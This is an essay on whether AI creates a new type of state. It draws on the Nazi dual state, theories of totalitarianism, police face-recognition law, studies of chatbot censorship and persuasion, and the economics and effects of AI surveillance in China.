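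Some judges resisted. In October 1934 the Prussian Supreme Administrative Court insisted that people could still appeal against the political police, and the following January it ruled that the decree had not extended police powers beyond their usual scope. But in May 1935 the court retreated, reasoning that a second Gestapo law had made the Gestapo a special authority and that no statute gave judges the right to review one. Judges could still review what ordinary policemen did on the Gestapo's behalf.

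The third Gestapo law, of 10 February 1936, explicitly barred administrative courts from reviewing the Gestapo's orders and affairs. Five weeks later, an administrative court heard the appeal of a missionary whom a district magistrate had expelled from his area. The magistrate did not belong to the Gestapo, and the same court had recently struck down an order expelling Roma from another district. But a printer's error had changed "orders and affairs" to "orders in affairs". The court used the misprinted wording to exempt from review any order in Gestapo affairs, whoever had issued it, and dismissed the missionary's appeal.

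By November 1938 the exemption also covered anything the ordinary police did under a general Gestapo order. The Gestapo could therefore remove a whole area of life from the courts by declaring an interest in it. Fraenkel noted that if the Gestapo reserved shooting matches for one favoured association, the owner of a shooting gallery could do nothing about a ban, even one that came from a personal quarrel.

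The Gestapo also argued that it was not doing the courts' job, because courts punished people for what they had done while it prevented what they might do. Under "protective custody" it could hold people indefinitely without trial. The authorities detained about 100,000 people in 1933, many of them in improvised camps where guards beat and sometimes killed them. The scandal led the interior ministry to issue rules in April 1934 that required a review of each case every three months and forbade using custody as a substitute for punishment. These rules probably helped the Gestapo in the long run, because as long as it described detention in a concentration camp as preventive, it was officially leaving punishment to the judges.

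### The administration and the party

As the Gestapo became independent of the courts, it was also becoming independent of the administration. Göring took it out of the interior ministry in November 1933, mainly to keep it away from his rival Wilhelm Frick, the national interior minister. In March 1934 he cut its remaining ties to the district governments, and a month later Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, took command of it.

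A decree issued with the law of February 1936 required provincial governors to comply with the Gestapo's instructions. This struck foreign reporters at the time. The New Zealand newspaper Press, in *Nazi Secret Police* (1936), carried a telegram from London saying that the secret police were now "the unchallenged masters of Prussia".

In June 1936 Hitler made Himmler chief of all German police, nominally within Frick's Interior Ministry. Himmler appealed to Hitler whenever Frick tried to control him. In May 1937 Frick gave up and declared that Himmler's decisions counted as the minister's own.

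Chapman (1970), in *The Totalitarian Police State*, considers Germany a modern police state by 1939, because the judiciary was powerless and the army and civil service let the police set the style of domestic government. In his account, it became a totalitarian police state when the police also replaced the party as the regime's ideologues. Hannah Arendt had also put the secret police at the centre of totalitarian rule.

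Chapman's account of this last step is the hardest to accept. It may be more accurate to say that one part of the party defeated the rest. Himmler's police were full of party men, and the SS had begun as a party organisation. The SS became independent after it murdered the leaders of the SA, the party's other private army, in the summer of 1934. Fraenkel thought that party and state had merged so far that the distinction between them was hardly worth making.

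On Chapman's account, the type of state changed because the police came to answer to no other institution, and he would have classified them the same way whatever equipment they used. The Gestapo worked largely with card files, informers and intercepted letters, which the Weimar police had also used. By the same test, a police force that adopts face recognition does not change the type of state if a court can still order it to switch the system off.

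The Gestapo did answer to Hitler, and Himmler would not have beaten Frick without him. *National and Regional Foundations* also warns against confusing extraordinary power with unlimited power, since the Gestapo's own directives limited what its officers could do and to whom. But Himmler's organisation could change those directives at any time, and no outsider could enforce them.

It is less clear whether the result was a new type of state. The answer to the second of the three questions, about institutions and law, had certainly changed since 1932. Fraenkel called Hitler the creator of a new form of absolutism, but placed it in a series that began with Prussia's monarchs and continued with its bureaucrats. The Nazis even revived an 1847 procedure that let officials move a lawsuit against the state from an ordinary court to an administrative one.

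### Fraenkel's dual state

Courts in Nazi Germany kept enforcing contracts, collecting debts and hearing trademark disputes. Fraenkel explained this by arguing that two states existed side by side. The normative state generally followed its own statutes and court decisions. The prerogative state exercised "unlimited arbitrariness and violence unchecked by any legal guarantees".

The prerogative state's important power was deciding whether a case belonged to it or to the normative state. The resulting boundary could be absurd. Courts could not question the confiscation of a papal encyclical, but they could review the seizure of six dream books and two packs of fortune-telling cards, because those were not political. Fraenkel compared his legal work to that of a railway switchman, because he tried to keep his clients on the normative track. Lawyers he knew worked to get their clients convicted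 in court, because a prison sentence was safer than the Gestapo.

Fraenkel thought the normative state survived because capitalism needs predictable law, an idea he took from Weber. Neumann disagreed, holding that law had already broken down in ordinary business too. He argued that an economy of many small competitors needs general rules, but a few giant firms can gain more from individual decrees. William Scheuerman summarises the dispute in *Trump 2.0 as 'Dual State'?* (Verfassungsblog, 2025). If Neumann was right, staying out of politics protected people less than Fraenkel supposed.

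Writers have recently applied Fraenkel's idea of the dual state to the United States. The law professor Aziz Huq argued in The Atlantic's *America Is Watching the Rise of a Dual State* (2025) that the Trump administration was creating a domain where law does not apply, while the courts kept operating. Mother Jones (2025) reports that Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson cited Fraenkel in a June 2025 Supreme Court dissent that warned of a "zone of lawlessness". *The dual state (1938)* (2025), a blog essay, finds close parallels between Nazi Germany in 1933–36 and the United States' use of presidential decrees and loosely regulated homeland-security police. An opinion piece in The Forward also cites the administration's position that immigration agents can force their way into homes without a warrant signed by a judge.

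The most careful version concerns immigration alone. In *What Constitution?*, Keyes (2026) places the enforcement agencies and the immigration courts, which belong to the Justice Department, in the prerogative state. She places the federal courts, which hear constitutional challenges and detainees' petitions, mostly in the normative state. But she identifies a basic difference from Nazi Germany. The normative state there functioned in name only, and only in limited areas of law, whereas American federal courts have so far generally resisted.

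Scheuerman objects that the comparison fits too many states. The political theorist Judith Shklar thought it described apartheid South Africa, as well as the United States until the Civil War and in some ways afterwards. Scheuerman also argues that Trump's changeable tariffs expose ordinary businesses to the president's whims, so the normative side is weaker than Huq assumed.

If dual states are common, as the first objection holds, a government that used AI to run one would be an example of an old type of state. But AI could make it much easier to decide who falls under the prerogative state. Tokson's *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* (2025) describes cameras in Xinjiang that match Uyghurs' faces against photographs from compulsory health checks and notify the authorities when someone reaches the edge of the neighbourhood. Elsewhere in China, some systems raise a "Uyghur alarm"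 on the basis of facial features. Fraenkel's clients could at least hope for a lawyer who would steer their case towards a court, whereas a camera that classifies people by their faces assigns them to the prerogative state before any case exists.

### What the law lets police do with AI

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned police from using live face recognition in public places, except to find missing people and victims of crimes such as kidnapping, to stop a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to locate suspects in certain serious crimes. National law must also permit these uses, and a judge or an independent authority must approve each one. In an emergency, police can start without approval, but they must apply for it within 24 hours, and if they are refused they must stop and delete the data. The Act also bans software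 that predicts whether a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits. It doesn't ban forecasts of where crime will happen, and its separate rules for searching recorded footage are not yet in force.

The Act also exempts systems that governments use exclusively for national security. Other laws still apply to those systems, including the European Convention on Human Rights. But the exemption resembles the one Prussia made in 1749 for political affairs, and how much it covers depends largely on who decides what counts as national security.

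The United States has no general federal statute on police face recognition. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required police to get a warrant for a week or more of someone's phone-location records, but it has not ruled on face recognition. State and local rules vary widely. San Francisco banned its police from using face recognition in 2019, and Santa Cruz banned predictive policing in 2020. Maryland has limited police face recognition to serious crimes since 2024 and does not allow arrests based on a match alone. Tokson counts hundreds of state and local agencies that use face recognition, and some have arrested the wrong person after a false match.

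China has more rules on surveillance than outsiders often assume. Its Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 allows cameras in public places only if they are needed for public security and marked by signs. Rules from June 2025 forbid face-recognition devices in hotel rooms, changing rooms and public toilets. But the police already cite public security as their purpose, and state bodies do not have to notify people whose data they handle if doing so would impede their work. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, helped write the 2025 rules. Citizens can sue the police over many administrative decisions, but the Communist Party supervises both the police and the judges who would hear the case.

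China would look stricter with its police than much of the United States if we compared only the written rules. A more telling comparison is whether someone outside the police can refuse them permission or penalise them afterwards. In the EU, a judge can refuse permission. In the United States, a judge can penalise the police afterwards if a defendant finds out and objects. In China, the party can do either whenever it wants, but citizens have little means of making it act.

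### Glukhin v. Russia

In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of him on the messaging app Telegram, identified him, and arrested him in the metro a week later. A court fined him 20,000 roubles for failing to give notice of a one-man demonstration, and he lost his appeal.

The European Court of Human Rights ruled in July 2023 that Russia had violated a peaceful protester's rights to free expression and private life. The court objected to the use of face recognition against someone who had endangered nobody, and to Russian law, which let police use the technology with hardly any limits.

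Glukhin had trouble proving that the police had used face recognition. Russian law did not require them to record such searches or give him access to any record. The judges accepted his account largely because the government did not explicitly deny it and offered no other explanation for how police had identified him so fast. A court that gave the police the benefit of the doubt could have dismissed that part of the case for lack of evidence.

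The judgment awarded him €9,800 in damages, but Russia had left the Council of Europe in March 2022 and then passed a law against enforcing the court's later rulings. Moscow kept its cameras, and after the funeral of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in March 2024, the Russian rights group OVD-Info reported that police had used them to trace mourners. The case shows that judges can apply ordinary legal principles to face recognition without much difficulty, but that their rulings achieve little when the government has already stopped obeying the court, as Russia's had for reasons unrelated to AI.

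### Whether courts can keep up with the tools

In one respect, software is easier to supervise than a police officer, because it can log every face search, including who ran it and why. An officer who scans a crowd by eye leaves no record. Legislators can require those logs, and judges can read them. Court action has also changed police practice. Robert Williams sued after Detroit police arrested him in 2020 because of a false facial recognition match, and in a 2024 settlement the city agreed not to arrest people on a match alone and to audit its earlier cases.

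Tokson thinks courts could go further. They could limit police searches of recorded video to places and people clearly connected to a reported crime, and forbid AI systems to generate crime reports on their own. Civilian boards could decide which crimes the systems may police. None of this requires new technology, but some of it would require judges to extend the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches, well beyond its present use.

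All of these remedies depend on someone finding out. A 2022 New Orleans ordinance restricted face recognition to searches for specific suspects in violent crimes, but The Washington Post reported in May 2025 that police had been receiving live alerts from a privately run camera network for about two years. Police worked in secret long before AI, but that work used to involve more people who might talk. Tokson points out that replacing workers with automation removes potential whistleblowers.

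Some abuses would not break the law. A network that detects every instance of speeding or jaywalking could give police lawful grounds to stop almost anyone, as Tokson notes, and they could then single out their political opponents. A judge reviewing such an arrest would find a real offence and a correct procedure. To show that the choice was political, the defendant would need to know about the other people the system had caught and the police had ignored.

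Predictive software creates a similar problem. When it marks someone as a future risk, the police may make extra visits without ever charging them, so the person never gets a trial at which to dispute the label. The Gestapo used the same reasoning to keep its far more violent "preventive" measures out of the courts. Someone on a secret risk list also has no document to contest, such as the expulsion order that the missionary of 1936 could show the judges.

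These problems are serious, but they differ from what happened in Germany. The Gestapo gained its freedom from the law openly, through a published statute and a court that gave in. The New Orleans police hid a practice that city law restricted, and their chief suspended the alerts after questions about it. Such concealment could become routine without changing the type of state, as long as judges would still enforce the law once they learned of a breach. The type would change if judges learned of a breach and could do nothing, as was true of the Prussian court by March 1936.

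## Totalitarianism: the earlier claim that technology had created a new form of state

By the 1950s, many political scientists thought "police state" was too mild a term for Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union. They called these regimes totalitarian, meaning that they sought to control all of society through ideology, a party, terror and modern technology. Italian Fascists had proudly called themselves totalitarian since the 1920s. The scholars of the 1950s also claimed that totalitarianism was a new form of state, and some of them thought new technology had made it possible. Their debate is therefore the closest precedent for the one about AI.

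### Terror without opponents

Hannah Arendt, a philosopher who had fled Nazi Germany, made the boldest case that totalitarianism was a new form of state. In *Ideology and Terror* (1953), an essay she later added to *The Origins of Totalitarianism*, she concluded that totalitarian rulers had not simply borrowed their methods from earlier tyrants.

Western philosophers traditionally described a tyrant as a man who rules without law, in his own interest and through fear. Arendt thought this did not fit Hitler or Stalin. They broke their own laws constantly but claimed to be carrying out a higher one. For the Nazis it was a law of nature, the struggle of races, and for the Bolsheviks a law of history, the struggle of classes. Neither struggle could end, because once the regime had eliminated one "dying class" it had to find another, or the supposed law would stop operating.

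A tyrant terrorises his opponents and can relax when they are gone. Arendt wrote that terror "becomes total when it becomes independent of all opposition". The police then choose victims by race or class, whatever they have done or thought, so nobody can stay safe by obeying. Ideology prepares people for this by training them to follow a premise to any conclusion. A loyal communist believed that the party was always right about history. If the party called him a criminal, he could deny it only by giving up the belief he had built his life on. Arendt thought this was largely why victims of Stalin's purges confessed to crimes they had not committed.

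Tyrants isolate people to keep them from acting together but mostly leave private life alone. Totalitarian rulers destroy private life as well. Arendt thought industrial society had made this easier by leaving masses of people lonely and superfluous. She held that every form of government rests on some basic human experience, and that no earlier form had rested on loneliness.

Historians have generally not accepted her account of how these regimes arose. But her argument matters for AI because technology plays almost no part in it. On her view, a government could read every message in the country and still be an ordinary tyranny if it punished only the people who opposed it.

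### Six traits, four of them technological

Carl Friedrich, a German-born political scientist at Harvard, gave technology a much larger role. In March 1953 he chaired a conference on totalitarianism in Boston, which Arendt attended, and proposed five traits that together marked out the new form. He and Zbigniew Brzezinski, later the US national security adviser, made it six in a book of 1956. The web page *The Totalitarian Syndrome* reproduces the list from the 1965 edition, which comes to this:

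1. an elaborate ideology that covers everything and promises a perfected future
2. a single mass party, typically led by one man
3. terror, physical or psychological, by the party or secret police
4. near-complete control of mass communication
5. near-complete control of weapons
6. central direction of the economy

They called the list a syndrome because the traits support one another, and they argued that the last four depended on modern technology. A king could not broadcast to his subjects. A monopoly of weapons gives a state more power when the weapons are tanks, which private citizens do not own, and planners need machines to do their calculations. No earlier autocrat had this technology, so none could have combined all six traits.

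Friedrich admitted that not all of the traits were new. Caesar had a secret police, he said, and the Church had an ideology. Friedrich and Brzezinski (1969), in *The General Characteristics of Totalitarian Dictatorship*, even described a totalitarian regime as "the adaptation of autocracy to twentieth-century industrial society", which sounds more like an extension of an old type of state than a new one.

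### Why Friedrich needed technology

Most liberals had a simpler explanation of what was wrong with these regimes: their officials were not bound by law, and citizens could not vote them out. In *Carl Friedrich's Path to "Totalitarianism"* (2023), Stephen Turner argues that Friedrich could not use this explanation because he had spent two decades attacking the ideas behind it. Friedrich believed that modern states must give officials wide discretion and that parliaments and courts cannot really control them. In the early 1930s he defended the German president's use of emergency powers and predicted that Germany would remain a constitutional democracy. In 1937 he conceded that the Nazis had made him look like a fool.

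On Turner's reading, Friedrich took features of normal states, such as official discretion and ideological parties, exaggerated them, and added new technology, and the result was a historically new form of state. Friedrich himself called the traits "logical exaggerations" of the technological state that everyone already lived in.

Turner clearly sides with Friedrich's liberal critics, and a list is not wrong just because its author had personal reasons for writing it. But anyone could repeat the procedure by taking the nominal human review that Sania and colleagues described, exaggerating it, adding AI and announcing a new form of state, without saying how much exaggeration makes a state new.

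The political scientist Harold Lasswell had a rival theory that did not require a ruling party. In the "garrison state" he described in 1941, specialists in violence become the most powerful group and spread their methods through the rest of society. His historical model was eighteenth-century Prussia, he counted prewar Japan as a case, and he worried that the American security state was heading the same way. Friedrich objected that the party was essential. He denied that a totalitarian society was a state at all, because the party had displaced the state's true authority.

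Lasswell's theory is closer to the third question, about whose cooperation rulers need. It also applies better to AI, because a government could build a garrison state with drones and databases and little or no ideology. But Lasswell assumed that the specialists in violence were people, who could use their position to make demands.

### What happened after Stalin

Stalin died in 1953, and his successors soon used much less terror. Friedrich and Brzezinski had partly foreseen this, thinking that fear might settle into habit and that people who grew up under the regime might come to support it. But if the Soviet Union was still totalitarian, terror could no longer be part of the definition, and Friedrich dropped it in the 1960s. Turner cites Achim Siegel's observation that this made the term cover more states, because each had to meet fewer criteria.

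The list had other problems. Fascist Germany and Italy left most firms in private hands, so the sixth trait fitted them badly. Historians also found that control of people's minds had been far from total. Local Nazi leaders could make townspeople come to meetings and cheer, but both sides largely knew it was a charade. Meanwhile, some researchers were applying the word "totalitarian" to more than a dozen regimes from before the twentieth century.

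Leonard Schapiro tried to defend the concept in *Totalitarianism* (1972) by letting the traits vary in strength. A regime could lack one trait and still count as totalitarian, and he included Kwame Nkrumah's short-lived government in Ghana as a weak case. That made the theory very hard to refute. Bäcker and Rak (2021) attribute this problem to the original list, because Friedrich and Brzezinski never defined what separates having a trait from lacking it.

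Sigmund Neumann, another refugee from Germany (not the Franz Neumann who classified dictatorships), raised a deeper objection. In an unpublished 1962 essay, quoted in Besier's *Totalitarianism as a 'political chameleon' in a time of transition* (2008), he said that a "careful catalogue" could not explain what totalitarianism was. He also thought that the successive theories had reflected changing times more than the regimes themselves. Theories of an AI-enabled state may likewise reflect the current preoccupation with AI.

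In a 1964 study of Franco's Spain, Juan Linz described authoritarian regimes as a separate type from totalitarian ones. They tolerate some pluralism, have a general mentality instead of a guiding ideology, do not try to mobilise the population, and leave power to a leader or small group who act within fairly predictable limits. Most of the world's dictatorships, including most of those still classed as totalitarian, fitted this description better than the totalitarian one.

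Even with clearer thresholds, a list of traits can miss a change in whom the leader depends on, and it can also suggest a change where none has happened. Between 1953 and 1964 the Soviet Union kept five of the six traits: its party, ideology, censorship, armed forces and planned economy. Yet Stalin could have his closest colleagues shot, whereas Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from office. The leader had come to depend on people who had once depended on him. So anyone who argues from a list of AI's effects that a state is new still has to say whose cooperation its rulers no longer need.

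### The same traits with AI

AI strengthens the four traits that Friedrich and Brzezinski considered technological, or makes them cheaper to maintain. Face recognition helps a secret police find people, and drones help whoever controls the weapons. Planners could process far more data than their Soviet predecessors, although factory managers could still lie to them about what their factories can produce. The totalitarian states of the 1950s already had all four traits without AI.

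Communications is the most interesting of the four because AI can answer individual listeners, which radio could not. Researchers have also tested communications more directly than the other three, by studying what chatbots refuse to help with and how well they persuade.

### Chatbots that refuse

A newspaper censor stops people from publishing, but a chatbot's developer can also stop them from getting help with a leaflet, a translation or a plan for a meeting. China requires providers of generative AI to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots follow the logic of the country's older censorship. Gary King and colleagues had found in 2013 that Chinese censors often left harsh criticism of the government online but removed posts that could bring people together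 for collective action.

Liu and colleagues gave political requests to ten models from the United States, China and the open-weight community, whose models anyone can download. In one experiment, they set the same request in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. The Chinese models refused substantially more often when it was set in China. In another, they varied whether the request would help people organise and whether it favoured the government. Whether the request would help people organise affected refusals more. The Chinese models were more likely to refuse requests to mobilise people even when the activity was peaceful and supported the government.

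This design is useful because simple counts of refusals can mislead. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports overall refusal rates of 3.9 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 1.2 per cent for GPT-5 from July to September 2025. The topics that the Chinese model DeepSeek refused most included freedom of speech in China and the persecution of intellectuals. But OpenAI's own moderation filter also flagged material about China's one-child policy and anti-corruption purge, presumably for reasons other than pleasing the Chinese government.

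*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) reports that two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, very often refused to answer questions in Russian about political figures. But some of these refusals occurred only because the model did not know who the person was. Even the experiments by Liu and colleagues cannot show that government rules caused the refusals, because Chinese and American models also differ in their training data and design.

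If the rules are the cause, developers have copied the targets of Chinese censorship but not its subtlety. The models also refused some plain criticism, which the state has reasons to tolerate, since it can learn from complaints what people are angry about. The strictest models were not the hardest to trick. In other ways the new censorship is more effective. Outsiders can count deleted posts, but only the user sees a refusal, and if developers train refusals into a downloadable model, they may persist wherever it is used.

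This extends censorship into private work that censors rarely reached before. It falls short of near-complete control of communication, because users can turn to another model unless the state blocks it. China restricts access to other models mostly with older methods, such as blocking foreign websites.

### Chatbots that persuade

Totalitarian parties relied on face-to-face persuasion as well as radio. Friedrich and Brzezinski described thousands of speakers and agitators who did this work. Chatbots could do some of it, and recent experiments suggest they would do it well.

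Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations in all. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human who was trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics. The table gives the change in agreement relative to that group:

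| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, four of them world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, had paid time to prepare and could win up to £1,000. When 43 of them returned after eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, they were still 4.1 points behind. Their disadvantage disappeared only when the researchers limited the AI to about 50 words per message at human writing speed. Its normal replies averaged 294 words and started in under a second. The AI seems to have won mainly by supplying more information faster.

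*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that conversations with an AI model were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a written message from the same model, and that 36 to 42 per cent of the persuasive effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later.

AI can also get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that people who discussed a real petition with a persuasive AI were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign it than a control group. But the conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the researchers warn that such conversations may be hard to scale up outside a paid survey. In another experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

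A government with this technology could probably do without many of its agitators. But none of these experiments tested an official chatbot on citizens who knew that the government ran it and had reasons to distrust it. Such a chatbot might persuade people less, or it might persuade them more because it could talk to them every day while the state silenced its rivals.

Arendt would have had a different objection, because she thought totalitarian education aimed to destroy people's capacity to form convictions. In her view, the ideal subject of totalitarian rule could no longer tell fact from fiction. A 13-point shift on a policy question is large, but it is still ordinary persuasion of people who can form opinions.

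### The party and the ideology

AI does not supply the first two traits on the list, an official ideology and a single ruling party. It can write any amount of doctrine, but an ideology in Friedrich and Brzezinski's sense also explains why these particular rulers have the right to rule. A ruling party gives ambitious people careers and a reason to want the regime to survive, which software does not do. China had both traits long before it had AI, so AI strengthens a party-state that already existed. A government that had AI but no party or ideology would not be totalitarian by their definition.

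*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that this gap makes authoritarian states weaker. An algorithm can only simulate loyalty to the party or the cause, and secret police cannot frighten it into confessing. The essay predicts that AI will make these states less secure in the long run, partly by making many of their citizens redundant and disaffected.

This may overrate loyalty, because a ruler does not need his software to believe in anything if it reliably does what he wants. Even the human servants of totalitarian regimes did not always need beliefs. Arendt describes how Heinrich Himmler selected SS candidates from photographs by racial criteria, with little regard for their convictions. She thought ideology had to prepare each person equally well to be an executioner or a victim. If machines did the killing, a regime would not have to prepare executioners and might need less ideology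 than Hitler's did.

### Postmodern totalitarianism and technofascism

Several writers have revived the old terms to describe states that use AI. In *The Road to Digital Unfreedom*, Larry Diamond (2019) warned that advances such as AI could feed a "postmodern totalitarianism". His main example was China's growing system of digital surveillance and social control. But China already had a ruling party and an official ideology, so it cannot show that technology produces totalitarianism without them.

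The 2021 essay *Human autonomy, technological automation (and reverse)* makes the stronger claim that the totalitarianism we now risk is new because it has no ideal. Twentieth-century regimes tried to force reality to match a vision of a perfect society, and the new kind would not. This may describe a possible future well, but such a regime would lack an official ideology, the first item on Friedrich and Brzezinski's list, so the essay needs some other reason to call it totalitarianism.

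In *Technofascism* (2026), the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh argues that digital technologies, their governance and their political context mirror features of fascism. An argument from resemblance has the same weakness as the 1950s list, since it gives no rule for how many features must match, or how closely. The comparison also points towards an old type of state, because fascism is a century old.

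*Technofascism and the AI Stage of Late Capitalism* (Blog of the APA, 2025) makes the sharper claim that the technology elite is a new form of oligarchy, because its symbolic power comes from the image of technology as an unstoppable force. This claim concerns the elite's title to rule, the subject of the first of the three questions, and it recalls Arendt's rulers who said they were only carrying out the laws of history. The type of state would change if people came to accept technological inevitability as a ground for ruling. So far, the politicians these businessmen support have to win elections.

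The NATO Association of Canada says technofascism works by collecting people's data and nudging their behaviour under the appearance of convenience. Historical fascists wanted people marching in uniform, so calling quiet steering fascism drops one of fascism's most recognisable traits, much as Friedrich dropped terror from his definition of totalitarianism.

### Control without mobilisation

Mobilisation means getting people to act in support of the regime, for example by attending rallies or volunteering for its campaigns. Communist Cuba could use neighbourhood committees and trade unions to bring more than a million people to Revolution Square. A state with enough AI might never need such a crowd. It could identify opposition organisers early and have AI systems refuse to help with their leaflets, without mobilising the rest of the population.

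Linz would not have called that totalitarian, because he treated the absence of mobilisation as a mark of authoritarian rule. He and Alfred Stepan later added a "post-totalitarian" type for late communist states, where the official ideology remained but few people believed it and mobilisation had become perfunctory.

Arendt's theory gives a less clear answer. If people can stay safe by behaving as the system wants, fear still guides their actions, which she associated with tyranny. But surveillance inside homes and private messages would attack private life, which she thought tyrants left alone. She also wrote that totalitarian rulers relied on ideology for "the limited mobilization of people which even they still need". The word "still" suggests that she saw this need as a limit on their power, not as part of its essence. A regime that killed whole categories of people without any human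 help would therefore come closer to her completed totalitarianism than Hitler's did. A regime that only watched and nudged people would still be a tyranny by most of her criteria, though an unusually well-informed one.

Linz's answer is more useful for classifying states because it bears on whom the ruler needs. Stalin needed millions of party members, informers and agitators. A ruler who can do without them has a different kind of state, but not necessarily a new one. Franco, for example, asked for little enthusiasm from most Spaniards after the civil war, though he still needed his army.

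## Surveillance: finding opponents with fewer informers

A ruler who wants to silence organisers and leave everyone else alone has to find the organisers first. Police collect information, identify the people in it, link what they know about each person, rank people by how dangerous they seem, and act against those ranked highest. AI makes collecting, identifying and linking much cheaper. Scholars disagree about how well it can rank people, and acting against them still mostly requires officers.

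### Doing it by hand

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, probably came closest to doing all of this with human labour. By 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time staff and roughly 189,000 informers in a country of 16.4 million, or one staff member for every 180 inhabitants and one informer for every 87.

Much of this labour went into collecting information. Informers reported on their colleagues and neighbours, and some 2,000 staff in the postal department opened about 90,000 letters a day. To link a report to earlier ones, an officer looked up the person's name in one card index to get a registration number, then used it to find the case in another. Officers read the reports and decided who deserved a closer look. Acting on the reports was also slow, because the Stasi often preferred to ruin people quietly, by spreading rumours about them or arranging for them to fail at work.

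China automated much of this before modern AI. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) describes the Golden Shield, a police project that began in 1998. A local police platform holds each resident's photo, ID number, address and household, and connects to a separate list of people the police want to watch closely. Hotels, internet cafés and stations have terminals that scan ID cards. If someone on the list, such as a petitioner with a complaint against local officials, books a ticket to Beijing, the system alerts the police in their home area. The police no longer need an informer to tell them about the trip, but they still have to send officers to the station to stop it.

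Cameras long had a different problem because someone had to watch the footage. Bruce Schneier's *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026) puts the number of surveillance cameras in China at over 600 million, far more than any police force could monitor. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union explains that software can now search stored video for, say, a man in a purple shirt with a violin case. Schneier's *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance* (2026) describes a newer development, in which people can ask an AI ordinary questions about footage and get answers. He compares this to the difference between surveillance and spying. Computers and networks made it possible to record where everybody goes, and AI makes it possible to understand what they are doing and saying.

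Schneier also expects software to take over some enforcement by detecting minor offences and fining people on the spot. That could work for jaywalking, but a fine will not stop a determined dissident.

Even with all this equipment, China's surveillance still relies on a very large number of people. In *The Sentinel State* (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei estimates that between 0.73 and 1.1 per cent of the population, perhaps as many as 15 million people, serve as informers. The top of that range is close to the East German share. He puts the specialised political police at no more than about 100,000, or roughly one for every 14,000 people, and says the party spreads the rest of the work among ordinary police, neighbourhood committees, universities and employers. He extrapolated the informer figures from scattered local records, and many informers probably report very little. Still,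 his estimates suggest that China kept its secret police small mainly through the party's organisation, and that cameras had not yet replaced informers.

### What it costs to have a machine read everything

The price of machine reading is falling quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75 per cent on an exam in PhD-level science cost about $0.30 a question in January 2025 and $0.0004 less than 18 months later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower but still very fast fall, of 5- to 10-fold a year. Roodman and Bye say that exam questions are an imperfect guide to commercial uses, and the same is true of police work.

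Suppose a government wanted to read everything that the people of a country the size of East Germany write or say on the phone. A rough estimate needs four assumptions:

- The country has 16 million people.
- Each of them produces 10,000 tokens a day. (A token is a piece of a word, so this is around 7,500 words of messages, posts and transcribed calls.)
- The model writes 200 tokens a day about each person, enough for a risk score and a short reason.
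- The government pays the list price of GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's cheapest GPT-6 model, which Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, gives as $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written.

Reading about one person's day then costs a tenth of a cent, and writing about it a hundredth of a cent. That comes to about 40 cents per person per year, or $6.4 million for the whole country. Paying the Stasi's 91,000 staff $20,000 each would cost $1.8 billion a year.

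The estimate leaves out the cost of intercepting messages, transcribing calls, storing everything and paying engineers. The government also could not read encrypted messages without breaking into phones or banning the apps. It would probably run a freely downloadable model on its own computers, since it is unlikely to send its secret files to OpenAI. Even if the true cost were a hundred times higher than the estimate, it would still be only about a third of that wage bill.

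Video costs much more. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that having an AI look at one frame every ten seconds from each of America's 100 million surveillance cameras would cost $30 billion a year. That is about a hundredth of a cent per frame, and at the same rate China's cameras would cost around $180 billion a year. Patel expects the price to fall tenfold every year, which would cut the American total to $300 million within two years. Police who only want to match faces can already do so more cheaply with narrower software.

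So the work of reading, which once occupied thousands of people, is becoming a minor expense. Most of the good evidence on whether this reading helps a ruler stay in power comes from China.

### What surveillance did in China before language models

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether face recognition reduces unrest. They took 9,267 protests, public demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news reports. They matched these with 28,023 contracts between government security agencies and face-recognition companies. In one contract, a police department in Heilongjiang ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

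Police bought more of the technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government between province and county) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it normally varies, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Something else, such as rapid economic growth, might have caused both, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only the unrest they could predict from local weather and protests elsewhere in China. The estimated effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

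It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because the places that bought most also had the most unrest. The researchers compared how much weather that favoured protest increased unrest in different prefectures. Where the police had one standard deviation more face recognition, the effect was about a quarter smaller. Where they also had more cameras, it was about half as large. Cameras without the software made no difference, and neither did AI bought by schools and hospitals.

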